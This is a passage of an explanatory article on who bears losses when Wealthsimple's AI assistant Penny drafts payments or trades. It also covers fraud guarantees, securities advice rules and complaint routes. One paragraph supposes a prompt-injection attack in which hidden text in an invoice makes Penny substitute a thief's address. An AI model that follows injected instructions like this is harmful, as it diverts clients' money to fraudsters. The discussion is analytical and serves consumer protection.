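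Colin Smith, Wealthsimple's vice-president of risk and decision science, testified to Parliament, and by early December the company had published his article *What I told Parliament about protecting our clients from fraud*. Testimony can influence future rules, but it does not add to what Wealthsimple owes clients under its agreements.

Penny could give scam victims a new argument. A client might tell an assistant more about the reasons for a payment than they would enter in a payment form, for example by writing, "The tax office says I have to pay $4,000 today or they'll arrest me." Wealthsimple would then have a record of an obvious scam before the payment went out. If Penny drafted the payment without a warning, the client could argue that the company was grossly negligent. Canadian courts would face the new question of whether a company "knows" what a client has told only its language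 model.

Responsibility is harder to assign in a prompt injection attack, where hidden text in an invoice makes Penny swap in a thief's address. The fraudster has deceived Wealthsimple's software, not the client directly. The client still approved the draft, so the guarantee's exclusion seems to apply. But the client arguably shouldn't bear the whole loss, because Wealthsimple chose the model, decided what it could read and designed the approval screen. A fair rule would make Wealthsimple repay the client unless the screen had clearly shown that the address was new.

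### An intruder in the account

A client has the best chance of getting their money back when someone else approved the payment. The guarantee promises to repay 100% of direct losses from unauthorized transactions, in personal accounts, if the client has met its conditions. Among other things, the client must:

- use passkeys on every device they log in from (a passkey is a login stored on the device, which the client typically unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN);
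- keep their devices up to date and free of malware;
- not share their login details or let anyone else use their device;
- report suspicious activity immediately, and no later than ten days after receiving the statement that shows it.

A client without passkeys has to rely on the chequing agreement, which excludes losses from unauthorized transactions even if the client kept their login details safe. The guarantee overrides the agreement where the two conflict, so a client could recover $20,000 with passkeys set up and nothing without them.

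The malware condition could matter a great deal when a session is stolen. Thieves often steal sessions by infecting a computer with software that copies the small file a website uses to recognize a logged-in visitor. A client with an infected laptop might fail the condition despite having used passkeys every time. If an intruder instead got in through a flaw in Wealthsimple's own chatbot, like the one Positive Security found at its bank, the client's device would be free of malware and the guarantee should apply.

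Even a successful claim may not cover the client's whole loss. Suppose an intruder asks Penny to sell $10,000 of an ETF and transfer the cash out, and the ETF rises 6% before Wealthsimple restores the account. The client should get back $10,000, but the $600 gain they missed may count as lost profit, which the guarantee excludes. The guarantee also excludes the fee for a rent payment that bounced in the meantime.

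A fault in Wealthsimple's software could also execute a draft that nobody approved. The guarantee does not clearly cover this, because it applies only to clients who were victims of fraud or theft. The client would still have a strong claim, since the company would have moved their money without an instruction.

Clients who give an outside agent their password are in a much weaker position. They break the guarantee's condition on sharing login details, and the chequing agreement separately forbids using a robot or other automatic tool to access the site. Wealthsimple will have to explain how both documents apply to ChatGPT and Claude once it lets clients connect them. The guarantee does not cover transactions by a person authorized to act for the client, and it was not written with AI assistants in mind.

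### Whether Penny gives investment advice

Canadian securities rules treat advising on investments and executing orders as different services. An adviser has to know the client's finances, goals and risk tolerance, and judge whether an investment suits the client. A dealer that only executes orders doesn't have to make that judgment, because the client chooses every trade, but it isn't allowed to recommend trades.

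Wealthsimple's self-directed accounts provide trade execution rather than advice. The company's disclosure for automated investing says that Wealthsimple Investments provides no investment advice, recommendations, suitability assessments or financial planning for those accounts. The client picks the securities and sets the targets, and software calculates and places the trades. Penny's recurring investments could work the same way, with the client naming the ETF and the amount and Penny setting up the schedule.

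Which side Penny falls on will depend on what it tells the client.

| What Penny does | Which side it is probably on |
|---|---|
| Drafts an order for 20 shares of a company the client named | Execution |
| States an ETF's annual fee | Information |
| Calculates how much RRSP room the client has left | Tax information, since it involves no particular investment |
| Compares three ETFs the client named | Information, unless it says which one to buy |
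| Picks an ETF for the client's RRSP and drafts the order | Advice |
| Notices spare cash and suggests a specific fund | Advice |

The securities rules become relevant when Penny recommends what to buy with an RRSP contribution. Telling someone how much to contribute is not a recommendation of a security. The Canadian Press, in a report carried by BNN Bloomberg, described Penny as giving RRSP advice, which is fair in the everyday sense of the word.

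Wealthsimple states in its AI disclosure that AI output, including output from features called "Digital Advice", is not financial, tax or investment advice. It also states that it uses account information only to produce general educational content, illustrations and projections. That description fits an assistant answering a question about fees, but it is hard to reconcile with one that checks a client's accounts, sets up recurring investments and adjusts them when the client's situation changes.

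Such a label probably won't settle the matter. In its 2018 guidance for order-execution-only dealers, CIRO's predecessor took a broad view of what counts as a recommendation, so a tool that steers clients towards particular investments can count as making one. The Canadian Securities Administrators, the umbrella group for provincial and territorial regulators, explained in a December 2024 notice on AI that existing securities law applies whatever technology a firm uses, and that firms remain responsible for their AI systems. The regulators also doubted that AI could yet replace human judgment in deciding what suits a client.

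Other brokers rely on similar disclaimers. Questrade says its assistant's responses are not tailored to anyone's finances or goals and do not recommend any security. Its terms specify "Manual Order Execution Only". Penny, however, can turn an answer into an order that the client can submit with one tap. If it answers a question about ETFs and shows a draft order for one of them underneath, many clients will reasonably take that as a suggestion to buy it.

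Suppose a client has $20,000 for a condo deposit due in six months, asks Penny where to put it, and approves a draft order for a fund that holds only shares. The fund then falls 15%, losing the client $3,000. If the client had named the fund, the client would bear the loss. If Penny chose it, the client could complain that Wealthsimple had recommended an unsuitable investment through an account that allows no recommendations. The AI disclosure would be a weak defence, because a dealer can't use a disclaimer to escape its regulatory duties.

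Penny should decline to pick investments in self-directed accounts and refer those questions to the managed service or a human advisor. Wealthsimple already offers financial advice under separate terms, which describe its recommendations as professional judgment that the client may follow or ignore. Declining would also support the company's warnings about impersonators. Wealthsimple tells clients in its scam guidance that it never recommends specific stocks, securities or cryptocurrencies, and clients would find that harder to believe if Penny regularly recommended them.

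### A wrong answer about an RRSP

The suitability rules offer little help to the client who contributed $15,400 because Penny missed $9,000 at another bank. Penny didn't recommend an investment, so the client would have to argue that Wealthsimple carelessly gave them false information and that they reasonably relied on it.

A small Canadian case supports this argument. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that they could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this because the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, and it awarded the customer about $650 in damages.

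The decision does not bind the courts, and Wealthsimple drafted its terms more carefully. Its AI disclosure tells clients not to rely on any figure an AI service produces, and says that AI content is not "information provided by Wealthsimple" under any client agreement. Clients also agree not to rely on AI services for financial, investment or trading decisions. A court might give that last clause less weight, since Wealthsimple promotes Penny for planning contributions and preparing trades. But the instruction to verify figures is clear, and a client who knew about their own $9,000 would struggle to blame the company for missing it.

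The client would have a stronger claim if Penny had the right information and still got the answer wrong, for example by using last year's maximum, but the amounts are usually too small to justify a lawsuit. The penalty in the earlier example was $70 for one month, so it makes more sense to ask the tax authority to waive it and Wealthsimple to refund it. A copy of the conversation could support both requests.

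### What the banking regulator has asked for

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises Canada's banks and other federally regulated institutions. *Canada’s banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks* (Chouiekh, 2026) reported on 7 October that OSFI was considering new minimum standards for banks because of advanced models and autonomous agents. The next day, OSFI (2026) released a risk update focused on the most advanced AI.

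OSFI has urged institutions to verify agents' identities and restrict their access to sensitive information, as Chouiekh reported. It has also published a bulletin about AI agents, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which explains that excessive permissions make unauthorized actions more likely, including attacks that use an agent's tools to extract data. The bulletin recommends managing agents as controlled technology assets and testing AI systems under normal and stressed conditions. Its warning about permissions supports the design described earlier, in which the model has no tool for executing payments.

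McCarthy Tétrault's *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector* explains that the bulletin is for federally regulated institutions and that OSFI's rules on technology and outside suppliers already apply to their AI systems. According to the law firm BLG (2025), a separate guideline on model risk, E-23, will cover these institutions' use of AI and machine learning from 1 May 2027.

Neither document appears to bind Wealthsimple, because it is not a bank and OSFI doesn't regulate any of the three companies in the table above. The documents may still affect it indirectly, because OSFI regulates the banks that hold its clients' deposits, and those banks could ask about Wealthsimple's controls as a condition of doing business. If Wealthsimple became a bank, OSFI's guidelines would apply to it directly. Clients are unlikely to get compensation under either document, since both are about how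 institutions manage risk.

### How to complain and seek compensation

After a scam or an account break-in, Wealthsimple tells clients to contact its support team immediately, reset their password if they can, and report the scam to the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre or the police. It also warns them to ignore anyone who offers to recover the money, because such offers are often a second scam.

If support refuses to refund a loss, the client can make a formal written complaint. A CIRO dealer generally has 90 days to give a substantive answer. A client who is unhappy with the answer, or doesn't get one in that time, can go to OBSI, which is free and can recommend compensation of up to $350,000. Investment firms have not had to follow OBSI's recommendations, although securities regulators have proposed making its decisions binding.

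OBSI should be able to hear a complaint about a trade, because CIRO requires its dealers to take part in OBSI's process. It is less clear whether OBSI would hear a complaint about a payment from the chequing account, because the client's contract is with Wealthsimple Payments, which is not a dealer. If the payment was an e-Transfer, the client could point out that Wealthsimple Investments carried it out. Wealthsimple could remove the doubt by stating which complaints about Penny it will let OBSI review.

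OBSI can disappoint even bank customers. Fraud accounted for 38% of its banking complaints in 2024, according to HillNotes. One senator complained in a Senate of Canada speech that the ombudsman seems unable to make a bank repay a victim if the bank followed its own policies, even when those policies clearly don't work. The same problem could arise with Penny if Wealthsimple's policy is to execute whatever the client approves, because a reviewer who asks only whether Wealthsimple followed that policy will nearly always side with the company.

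The remaining option is to sue. The chequing agreement requires clients to sue in Toronto under Ontario law, although some provinces, such as Quebec, let consumers sue in their home province despite such a clause. Ontario's small claims court hears claims of up to $50,000, which is enough for most mistaken payments but not for the largest transfers through Wealthsimple Pay.

Deposit insurance does not cover any of these losses, because CDIC pays only when a member institution fails. The Canadian Investor Protection Fund also protects clients only if Wealthsimple Investments becomes insolvent. Personal cyber insurance has become more popular over the past two years, according to Global News' *If an AI hack targets your bank account*. Before buying a policy, a client who plans to use Penny may want to check whether it covers payments they approved themselves, because a policy that covers only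 break-ins would not cover most of the mistakes Penny is likely to make.
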